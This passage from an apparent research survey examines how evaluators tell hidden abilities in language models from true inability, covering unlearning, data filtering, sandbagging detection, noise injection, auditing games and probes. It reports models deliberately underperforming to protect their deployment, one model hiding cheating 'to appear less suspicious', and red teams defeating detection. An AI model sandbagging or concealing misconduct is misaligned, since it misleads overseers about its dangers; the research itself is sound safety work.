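The amount of transfer may still indicate what kind of damage unlearning did. In a simple linear network with random damage and unrelated questions, relearning *k* answers reduces the average squared error on the others by a fraction *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of weights. With 628 facts and 8 billion weights, the reduction would be close to zero. A language model is far from linear, so this is only a rough guide. But Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that unlearning had not damaged each fact separately. It had probably changed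 something that many facts share, such as a general tendency to avoid the right answer, which is much closer to a failure of access.

### Knowledge kept out of training

Most of these experiments lack a comparison with a capable model that never learned the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed documents related to dangerous uses of biology from the training data, then tested the models on facts that are related to such uses but harmless in themselves. The stronger of their two filters removed about 8 to 9 per cent of documents, with no apparent harm to the models' general abilities.

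For comparison, they trained a model on the unfiltered data and then suppressed the same knowledge with circuit breaking, a technique similar to the one used for the harder locked models. Filtering and circuit breaking lowered scores on the biology questions by similar amounts. An evaluator who only asked questions would have struggled to tell the two models apart, but further tests clearly distinguished them.

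| Test | Knowledge suppressed after training | Knowledge filtered out beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Knowledge soon returned | No change |
| Fine-tuning on the missing subject | Knowledge returned much sooner | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens |
| Answer included in a passage in the prompt | Model still tended to fail | Model could use the passage |
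| Fine-tuning and the passage together | Model succeeded | Model succeeded |

Fine-tuning on unrelated text is the most useful of these tests. General articles cannot teach the missing biology, so the suppressed knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights. The test needs no expert examples and, unlike Deeb and Roger's method, could in principle work for skills as well as facts. It won't detect every hidden ability, since stronger suppression might survive unrelated training.

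The passages had the opposite effect to what a clinician would expect. They helped the filtered model, which lacked the knowledge, but did little for the suppressed model, which had it. The filtered model only had to read the answer in the passage, whereas circuit breaking had disrupted the suppressed model's ability to work with the subject at all.

The filtered models also provide the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other researchers have consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. If a filtered model needs thousands of steps on the missing subject and a suppressed one needs only a few hundred, the difference is strong evidence that the suppressed model still had much of the knowledge. This comparison covers only facts in fairly small models. Skills that a model can assemble from ordinary material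 are harder to keep out.

Hacking may be a skill of that kind. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by early November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Moonshot then measured how often its models could exploit flaws in real software. The released version succeeded on 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material included and 33.3 per cent for the earlier Kimi K3.

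The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model still achieved more than four-fifths of the uncut version's improvement over K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The cuts therefore probably came too late to remove whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning, so this result doesn't show that filtering fails in general.

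The rest of the improvement has at least two plausible explanations. The extra training in coding and other work may have taught the model skills that also help it exploit flaws, or it may have made the model better at using what K3 had stored. The three scores fit either explanation. To distinguish them, Moonshot could train a similar model from scratch without the attack material, give it the same later training and measure how much its score rose, but this would be extremely expensive for a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

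### Fine-tuning as an attacker would

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it asked a more practical question about how dangerous the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could become if someone deliberately trained it for harm. Answering that question doesn't require deciding whether the training retrieves an ability or teaches it, since an attacker can use the ability either way.

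In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for the biology tasks and a coding environment for the security ones. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the level the company calls "High" capability in both areas. Compared with other downloadable models, gpt-oss increased what was possible in biology slightly at most.

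OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach "High" capability, even with OpenAI's advanced training methods. On most of the biology tests, another downloadable model already scored at or near the same level. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

A low score after this kind of training is more reassuring than a low score after prompting, because it is evidence both that the model didn't already have the skill and that a capable team couldn't add it with similar effort. Safety cases that rely on fine-tuning use low scores this way. However, reinforcement learning can miss a hidden skill if the model almost never succeeds at first, as happened with the locked mathematics models. An attacker with better examples might then get further than OpenAI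 did.

A high score would have been harder to interpret, because the model might have needed only a few examples to reach it, or OpenAI's full resources. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to record how the score rises with the amount of training.

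## Whether deliberate failure can be told from inability

The clinical signs of lost access and lost storage apply to a patient who is trying to answer. A patient who fails on purpose can choose her pattern of errors. She could miss the same rare words on Monday and Friday, ignore every hint, and pass for a clear case of semantic dementia. A model that held back on the 100 programs could likewise fail on the same 30 in every run, and an evaluator who applied the clinical reasoning would take its score as a fair measure of its ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which evaluators rate a model as "medium risk" when its real ability to carry out cyberattacks is "very high risk".

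*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The model scores well below its ability, and the model or its developer has deliberately caused this. Sandbagging is therefore a kind of access failure, since the model has the ability but does not show it. To establish sandbagging, an evaluator needs evidence that there is a gap between score and ability and that the gap is deliberate. Most available methods provide evidence only of the gap.

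### Instructed, trained and self-initiated cases

Instructed sandbagging is easy to produce. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which questions much of the research on scheming by AI models, describes an early experiment in which a system prompt told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, but readily gave the right answers under other instructions. The experiment shows that a model can fail on request, and a developer who wanted a low score could exploit this, but it is not evidence that models fail deliberately without such an instruction.

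Researchers have also trained models to underperform, mostly by password-locking them. Training could also cause underperformance by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* mentions that unlearning might only hide knowledge, and that training against refusals might replace open refusals with quiet failures.

Cases in which a model underperforms without being told to are harder to find and interpret. In a 2024 experiment by Meinke and others, models taking a mathematics test found a note in their files saying that a high score would prevent their deployment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 all underperformed. Tice and colleagues adapted the experiment for Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. Its system prompt encouraged it to do its best, but after reading the note it solved only 20 of 30 school mathematics problems. In one wrong answer, it reasoned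 that "providing the correct answer might jeopardize my deployment".

The researchers did not tell Mistral Large to fail, but they gave it a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* calls a similar message about deployment a "secondary instruction". A model might well read such a message as a hint about what its developers want, so the behavior being tested is somewhere between following instructions and acting on its own initiative.

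*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a stronger prompt. It tells the model that its goal is to help as many users as possible, that developers would modify it if it scored high on a dangerous-capability evaluation, and that it should therefore underperform covertly. The researchers check whether the model scores lower when it believes it is taking such an evaluation than when the prompt contains only the task. Sandbagging means scoring below the model's actual ability, which the evaluator may not know. The score on the task-only prompt therefore serves as the baseline, unless the model suspects a test there too.

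Evidence from models in ordinary training and use is much thinner. *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions one case of apparent deliberate underperformance. The model had used leaked answers to train unfairly accurate models, then submitted a worse one "so as to appear less suspicious". It was concealing the results of cheating, so the case is better evidence of deception than of a hidden skill. The summary also reports that in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from a behavioural audit, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Recognising tests is one of the abilities a model would need to sandbag selectively.

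For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging. It also reports that the model was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts instructing it to assert things it knew to be false. That makes instructed sandbagging a more immediate concern than self-initiated sandbagging. The monitoring result is reassuring only to the extent that monitoring would catch a model that sandbags, and Anthropic cannot measure how often it would without known examples of sandbagging.

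### What a model would do if it tried

Philosophers have long analysed a person's ability to do something as the fact that she would succeed if she tried. Applying this to a language model requires a substitute for trying, because it is unclear whether a model tries in the sense a person does. One proposal is to count a model as trying to do a task when that aim best explains its output. The model then has the ability if, under some prompt and settings, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

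An evaluator can test whether a model is trying by changing the question. If a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model whose prompt tells it to answer "57" to everything fails the first check, so its correct answer to the original question is not evidence that it can add.

This account is most useful for failures where the model never attempted the task. If 40 of the 70 failures were refusals and the other 30 were attempts, the model succeeded on 30 of the 60 programs it tried, which is a more worrying result than 30 out of 100. On this account, refusal training makes the model try less often but doesn't change how well it does when it tries. The 50 per cent success rate may not extend to the 40 refused programs, however, because they might be harder, and success on attempted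 tasks is weaker evidence about the rest when the model attempts fewer of them.

Sandbagging makes it unclear what counts as "trying". Imagine a model that adds correctly and then always reports one more than the answer. It gives 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, and it gives the same answers when the questions are reworded. It passes both checks, so the test counts it as trying to add and failing. The evaluator would notice this regular error and find a better explanation. But if the errors resemble those of a weaker model, inability and deliberate failure can be explanations that predict the same answers to every question the evaluator thinks to ask.

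A system may also be unable to try. Someone with a severe phobia might easily pick up a spider if she tried but be unable to make herself try, and most people would say she can't do it. Philosophers have raised objections of this kind since the 1960s. If training could make a model never attempt a cyberattack, whatever the prompt, the conditional might still imply that it has the ability. For safety, the right answer depends on who has the weights. Someone who can retrain the model may be able to make it try, so its developer should count the ability, even though someone who can only send prompts could not use it.

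### Scoring below chance

Forensic neuropsychologists can test for deliberate failure without defining what it means to try. They often examine people who may gain from appearing impaired, such as those claiming compensation after a head injury. In a typical symptom validity test, the examiner shows a series of pictures, then pairs each one with a new picture and asks which of the two the person saw before. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so a score of only 30 out of 100 is very unlikely to come from guessing. A person who scores that low probably recognises the right pictures and avoids them.

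The same reasoning works with four options. A person or model that guesses on 100 questions should get 25 right on average, and the probability of getting *k* or fewer right is

P(X ≤ *k*) = Σ C(100, *i*) × 0.25^*i* × 0.75^(100 − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

where C(100, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* answers are right.

| Score out of 100 | Probability of scoring this or lower by guessing |
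|---|---|
| 17 | 3.8% |
| 15 | 1.1% |
| 14 | 0.5% |
| 11 | 0.04% |

The cut-off is 17 if the evaluator accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accusing a guesser, and 14 if the evaluator accepts only a 1 per cent risk. Evaluators who test many models or subjects need a stricter cut-off, because a guesser will eventually score that low by chance.

Few sandbagging models would score as low as 14, the 1 per cent cut-off for guessing on 100 four-option questions. A model that can answer *K* questions, deliberately misses them all and guesses on the rest will average (100 − *K*)/4, so to average 14 it must be able to answer 44. With two options per question, as in most clinical tests, the cut-off is 37 and the model needs to be able to answer only 26. But a model sandbagging to stay just under a threshold of 50 can score 49, so it doesn't need to go near either cut-off.

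*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who fake their symptoms, and that clinicians rely on combinations of tests. Although a low enough score is strong evidence of deliberate failure, a score above the cut-off is weak evidence of honesty.

### Three small models told to fail

In April 2026 Cacioli tried the method on three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The test had 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The prompt told the models to underperform deliberately and to act like a much weaker model. They had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning.

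When the models were told to do badly, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6 per cent. Qwen and Phi gave the same answer as before to most questions. Llama changed its answers, but mainly by choosing middle letters such as E (31.8 per cent of its answers) and F (26.1 per cent). On physics questions where E was correct, its score rose by 32.7 percentage points.

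When told to choose the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4 per cent and Phi as low as 3.0 per cent. Both models could therefore avoid right answers, at least outside law, where neither was clearly below chance, but they did not do so when asked to underperform. Llama did not fall below chance even with the more explicit instruction.

The study was a hard test of the method, because a model that follows an instruction to act like a much weaker one should move towards chance, not below it. A more direct instruction seems to have produced a below-chance score in another study. Tice and colleagues told models to get "the vast majority" of their answers wrong, and their results imply that one of them, Phi-3-medium, scored below 10 per cent on multiple-choice science questions. That is far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, provided most of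 its answers were in a valid form.

The first study kept each question's options in a fixed order, so Llama's preference for E and F might have come from the wording of the options in those positions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by shifting all ten options by a random number of places, with those at the end moving back to the start. This changed every option's position but kept their order relative to one another.

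Llama was again the only model to follow the instruction. It chose E 51.2 per cent of the time with the original order and 49.9 per cent after the move. It scored 72.1 per cent when the right answer was at E and 4.3 per cent when it was at A. Its overall preference followed position.

The results for individual questions were less clear. Llama kept the same letter on 37.3 per cent of them, below the 50 per cent threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirmation, and followed the moved text on 19.7 per cent. The model seems to have strongly favoured the middle letters without entirely ignoring the content. Some details also changed between the studies. For example, the preference for E differed in strength, and Phi no longer showed the preference for J it had shown in the first study.

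A sudden preference for one answer position could be a warning sign of sandbagging, and it is very easy to check. But only one small model has shown it clearly, and nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would cause it. A more capable model might sandbag by spreading its wrong answers evenly across positions.

Position preferences can also lead to false accusations. If the right answer is C on only 10 of 100 four-option questions, a model that knows nothing and always answers C will score 10, well below the cut-off. The evaluator can prevent this by putting right answers in each position equally often. Misleading questions are harder to correct for, because a model with a common misconception may choose the tempting wrong answer every time while doing its best. The cut-off assumes that a model without the knowledge would guess evenly, and ordinary exam questions do not guarantee that.

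A model still needs information about which answers are right to avoid them reliably. But the tasks on the 100 programs are not multiple-choice, and a model that guesses at an attack will almost never succeed, so no score can fall noticeably below chance. An evaluator could add a forced-choice test, for example by showing four sections of a program and asking which contains the flaw. A score reliably below 25 per cent would be good evidence that the model can locate flaws, though not that it can exploit them.

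### Adding noise to the weights

If something in a model suppresses its performance, random damage might disable the suppression before it destroys the skill. To test this, Tice and colleagues added small random numbers to the weights of several models. They tried about 100 strengths of noise, each with five random patterns, and divided the best score by the score without noise. This improvement ratio should stay close to 1 for a model already performing at its full ability, because noise should rarely raise its score.

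The average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models without a reason to underperform, and from 1.18 to more than 10 for models prompted or trained to underperform. A simple classifier using only this ratio was 96.2 per cent accurate on models it was not trained on. In the experiment with the note about deployment, two noisy copies of Mistral Large solved all 30 problems, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note. When the note instead said the model would not be deployed if it scored poorly, the ratio was only 1.08, so picking the best of many noisy copies does not explain the recovery.

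A large ratio can arise without any skill returning. A model that avoids right answers may score 5 per cent on a four-option test. If noise merely scrambles its answers, its score will rise to about 25 per cent, a ratio of 5. The evaluator should therefore check that the noisy model also beats chance. Mistral Large passes this check easily, because guessing would solve almost none of the 30 written mathematics problems.

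Noise is attractive because it requires no worked examples and no theory of where the suppression lies. But a higher score after noise shows only that the model could have done better, and noise might also raise a score lowered by an ordinary access failure. The results were also much weaker on the models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where those models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well, with standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.08. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the averages would correctly flag about 60 per cent of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36 per cent of the others.

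### An auditing game with five models

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran the games in 2025 to test how well evaluators can detect sandbagging when they do not know beforehand which models are doing it. A red team prepared five models, which a blue team could compare with a small model it knew to be honest. The blue team had to decide which of the five were sandbagging and on which tests. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 with training allowed. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that the blue team assigned to each model.

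| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team correctly identified Oak as a sandbagger but also suspected all three honest models. It wrote that only Cedar should be deployed, though Cedar was sandbagging too. To win, the team had to assign every sandbagger a probability of at least 90 per cent. That rule may have encouraged extreme probabilities, but it does not explain why the team trusted Cedar. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. A developer trying to hide sandbagging can defeat current detection methods.

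Yew shows that an evaluator's expectations can make inability look like deliberate failure. It was a small model that appeared larger than it was, and it was not failing deliberately. The blue team expected more from a model of that apparent size and found some of its ordinary mistakes suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. Because the team did not know what Yew could do, it mistook Yew for a stronger model that was hiding its abilities.

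Better prompts did not help separate the models. Some honest models gained more from them than Cedar did, and even irrelevant text sometimes raised scores. The blue team could not reliably predict how much an honest model should gain, so it could not tell which improvements were suspicious.

Training was much more effective. The blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution from a stronger model, and Cedar's scores rose so sharply across several tests that the team changed its mind. The team ran out of time to train Oak this way on the hacking challenges. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on those challenges, so the team wrongly became less suspicious of it. When the researchers later trained Oak on one solved hacking challenge, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

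The password that unlocked Oak raised its score on those challenges by only 13 points. The other 22 or so points must have come from something besides the planted sandbagging, perhaps new learning or better use of skills that Oak was not hiding. Honest models also improved after training on one example. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks even when the example came from a coding test. A gain after training, even one that spreads to other tasks, is therefore not enough to identify a sandbagger.

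*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers focus for now on removing underperformance, because training on the test itself brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, whether or not anyone had identified them. That makes sense when developers only need to know how dangerous a model is, because the reason it originally failed doesn't affect the answer.

The approach is less useful for open-ended work such as research, where evaluators may be unable to write or recognise a good example. It also does not show whether a model was failing deliberately. Baobab and Cedar both improved with training, but only Cedar had been withholding an ability. If a company cannot tell which kind of model it has, it does not know whether to trust the model's results on tests that lack training examples.

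## Whether the inside of a model can decide the question

An evaluator who has a model's weights can examine how the model computes an answer as well as the answer itself. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which the next layer uses as input. If the hidden states contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, the failure looks like one of access. Neuropsychologists have no method this precise, since a brain scan can show that a patient's temporal lobes have shrunk but not whether she still has the concept of a camel.

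### Reading answers from hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. To build one that detects right answers, a researcher collects a model's answers, labels each one right or wrong, and records the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

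Training the probe adjusts its weights *w* and constant *b* but doesn't change the model. Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten sets of questions. The probes worked best at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at those tokens had an AUC of 0.85 for one Mistral model, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities. The researchers then drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. On questions where the model usually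 answered wrongly or had no clear preference, this sometimes raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

However, the probes rarely did better than the output probabilities on tasks that needed different skills from those they were trained on. An evaluator therefore needs labelled successes and failures on similar tasks. The model that broke 30 of 100 programs provides only 30 successes, and those programs may be unlike the other 70.

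A probe of this kind may also detect only the model's uncertainty, rather than knowledge of the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Inside-Out* by comparing answers to the same question. They asked three models about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. To measure knowledge of a fact, they paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated the proportion of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher.

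One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma 2 9B's probability of generating them put the right answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by its probability of calling them correct, when asked, did so in five, and ranking them by the probe's score did so in all eight.

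Across all the questions, the probe scored on average 40 per cent higher than the best method using output probabilities, as if a score of 0.50 had risen to 0.70. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling would have suggested that the model lacked those facts.

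This is good evidence of an access failure, but the researchers had to add the missing answer to the list. The probe used the hidden state after the model had processed that answer, so the test measures recognition, like a multiple-choice question. The probe might also score a real author's name above names the model had made up, which takes less knowledge than linking the author to the book. Using the probe to choose among the answers the models did produce raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent.

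### Information that the model may not use

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its answers, or it can learn to do the task itself. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear probe trained on a language model's hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics better than the model's own text did. The model may have stored the statistics without being able to state them. Alternatively, its hidden state may represent a region as rich and urban, and the probe could learn that such regions tend to have low unemployment and estimate a figure that the model never stored. In that case the probe would supply part of the ability, as a hint can when it gives away part of the answer.

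Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They assigned each word a random but fixed label and trained a second probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising. They called the difference between the two probes' accuracies selectivity. If the first probe scores 92 per cent on the real labels and the second scores 88 per cent on the random ones, selectivity is only 4 points, and the first probe's success is weak evidence about the model. Scores of 85 and 55 per cent would be much better evidence.

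High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Ravichander and others that probes can be very accurate for properties a model does not need for its task. Elazar and others tested use more directly in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing a property from the hidden states and measuring the effect on the model's main task. If performance does not change, the model probably was not using the property.

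An access failure complicates this test because the model does not use stored information that it cannot retrieve. Removing that information should leave the wrong answer unchanged, just as removing irrelevant information would. The evaluator should instead remove it under conditions where the model succeeds, such as after a helpful prompt. If the model then fails, it was relying on that information.

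*Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives a clear example of a model acquiring information before it can express it. Partway through training, the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B already distinguished singular from plural subjects, but its outputs did not. A model's final step converts hidden states into token probabilities. In a smaller model from the same family, the researchers kept the hidden states from early in training and replaced only this step with the finished model's version. Accuracy on matching verbs to subjects rose from 80.0 to 92.5 per cent. Since the hidden states were unchanged, at least that part of the failure was one of access.

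### What the output probabilities already reveal

Much of what a probe finds is also present in the model's output probabilities, which some evaluators can get without access to its hidden states. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the probe signal across 14 models.

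*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) compares hidden states with outputs in 12 models. It uses a very simple readout based on the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers. On three knowledge tests, this readout was less accurate than the best output-based method in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it did better in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Hidden states may therefore add most when something pulls the model towards a particular wrong answer.

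In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. Part of that separation came from how plausible the conclusions sounded without their premises.

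The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.89, so most of the information had reached the output. But the score for "yes" was always higher. On average, the difference was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change to "no". When the researchers moved only that point, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Four worked examples in the prompt also raised it to 81 per cent, mostly by shifting the score differences towards the point where the answer changes. This is direct evidence that the prompt worked mainly by correcting a bias and left the model's ranking of the conclusions largely intact.

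Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to separate three causes of failure in a model whose answers are no better than chance:

| Cause | Probe | Output probabilities | Expected remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias towards one answer | Accurate | Accurate | Move the threshold or change the prompt |
| Concealed information | Accurate | Near chance | Use the hidden states |
| No detectable information | Near chance | Near chance | None |

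Most of the gap in their experiments was bias. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores. When models wrote out their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. An evaluator should therefore check what can be learned from the outputs before reporting hidden knowledge.

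### Attention heads in models told to fail

Access to the inside of a model seems most useful in cases of sandbagging, since a model that fails on purpose can control its answers. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba and colleagues looked for a change in how a model's attention heads work together. Attention heads are the components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Studies of people had found that connections between brain regions shift during deception, and the researchers applied the same kind of analysis to models.

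They gave each of four models 400 multiple-choice questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and one giving the model a reason to answer wrongly. For every question, they recorded each head's output at the last token of the prompt. They then measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of heads varied together across the questions, and connected the most strongly related 25 per cent of pairs to form a graph. The honest and sandbagging graphs therefore had the same heads and the same number of connections, but differed in which heads were connected.

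Next, they used a separate set of honest answers to sort the heads into groups that tended to vary together. In all 16 combinations of four models and four sorting methods, the average head had fewer connections within its own group when the model was sandbagging. For Mistral-24B with one method, the share of all possible connections that linked a head to its group fell from 7.0 to 5.9 per cent. Across the 16 combinations, the drop ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points. On two of the models, prompts asking for random answers or refusals had much smaller effects than sandbagging.

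To test whether the affected heads mattered, the researchers took those that had lost the most connections within their groups and set their outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt. Mistral's accuracy while sandbagging rose from about 24 to 53 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's from about 27 to 65 per cent. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads had almost no effect. In a larger check on Mistral with 13,228 questions, the gain was smaller, at 12 to 18 points. Across all 16 combinations, the intervention lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points, so the selected heads contributed little to honest answers.

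The results were weaker when the researchers had trained the suppression into the model. On two password-locked models, they used prefilling, which means starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer. Prefilling alone produced scores of 57 and 50 per cent. Also switching off the selected heads added at most half a point. Training adjustments to those heads gave 52 per cent on both models, much better than ordinary fine-tuning but no better overall than prefilling. The method clearly outperformed both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning on only one of the four models with trained suppression.

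In all these cases, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to underperform, so they already knew the cause. They also needed an honest run for comparison. For the locked models they used the prefilled replies, which works only if prefilling already brings out some of the hidden ability. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging but has never seen the model do its best may have no honest run. The study also did not test whether connectivity falls when a model fails because it lacks the knowledge. Without that comparison, an evaluator cannot tell from a drop in connectivity whether a model is sandbagging or unable to do the task.

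Other methods also depend on how the suppression works. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a small edit to the activations matched fine-tuning at bringing out hidden abilities in password-locked models but failed on circuit-broken ones. Its internal sign of sandbagging worked on new sets of questions but not on other kinds of suppression. A developer could also exploit knowledge of how the suppression works. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its causal model could help someone train sandbagging that resists detection.

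Niyigaba and colleagues have identified parts of a model that help suppress its performance, but this falls well short of a processing theory. They do not explain what the heads do or where the suppressed knowledge is, and they say that their methods do not establish a causal link between the graphs and sandbagging. Villuri and colleagues come closer, although they cover only one-word answers. They identify the information, the fault and the remedy. They also predicted that a model's accuracy would follow the size of the bias, and it did across 90 combinations of models and prompts.

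### What fine-tuning changes inside

If researchers could see what fine-tuning changes inside a model, they might be able to tell whether it retrieves an ability or teaches one. Some have tried by comparing circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task, before and after fine-tuning.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examined the simple task of completing sentences such as "After Ann and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with the right name. Fine-tuning strengthened the components that already did this and caused others to take on the same function. It did not create any new mechanism, even with longer training. It also strengthened some heads that work against the right answer, so a stronger component does not always mean better retrieval.

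*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) objects that models already do this task well, with about 98 per cent accuracy in one case, so they have little left to learn. It therefore studied tasks on which models started out poorly and improved with training. New circuits did appear, and changes in the connections between components mattered more than changes in the components themselves.

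The two results are compatible. Training seems to amplify what a model can already do and to build new circuits for tasks it cannot yet do. But a circuit made by connecting existing components differently is hard to classify. If one component detects where an input overflows and another calculates addresses, a new connection between them might give the model an attack it could never carry out before. One could call that either a new skill or better access to two old ones. Examining the change would show how much the training had to add, but not which description is right.

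### Why a skill is harder to find than a fact

These methods are better at finding a suppressed ability than at showing that an ability is absent. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a reason. The model computes whether to refuse a question or make up an answer, so something inside it must represent that decision. It need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world. In that study, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over predictions based on information about the question. Similarly, sandbagging must leave some trace in the computation, but inability may not leave a distinctive one.

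A failed probe is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. For a fact such as the name of a band's bassist, a researcher can at least try many layers and tokens, because the answer is a single item that a hidden state could contain.

A skill that takes many steps may not be stored anywhere in the model as an answer a probe could read. Villuri and colleagues tested this with a problem in which an ant makes several moves on a grid and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. The probe's AUC was 0.70 on paths of two or three moves but only 0.58 on paths of four to six, where the output scores did no better. They classify the longer paths as having no hidden answer to recover, which is correct for a model that has to answer at once. But if the model can reliably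 work out one move, it could follow a longer path by writing down each position, and no probe would find the final position before the model had worked it out.

In that case, the weights store a procedure, and the answer forms only as the model carries it out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into runs where it had to answer immediately. Some of these states led it to the right answer, and probes were better at predicting which ones would do so than position in the reasoning alone. This suggests that the reasoning creates useful states that an immediate answer lacks, although the weights are the same in both runs.

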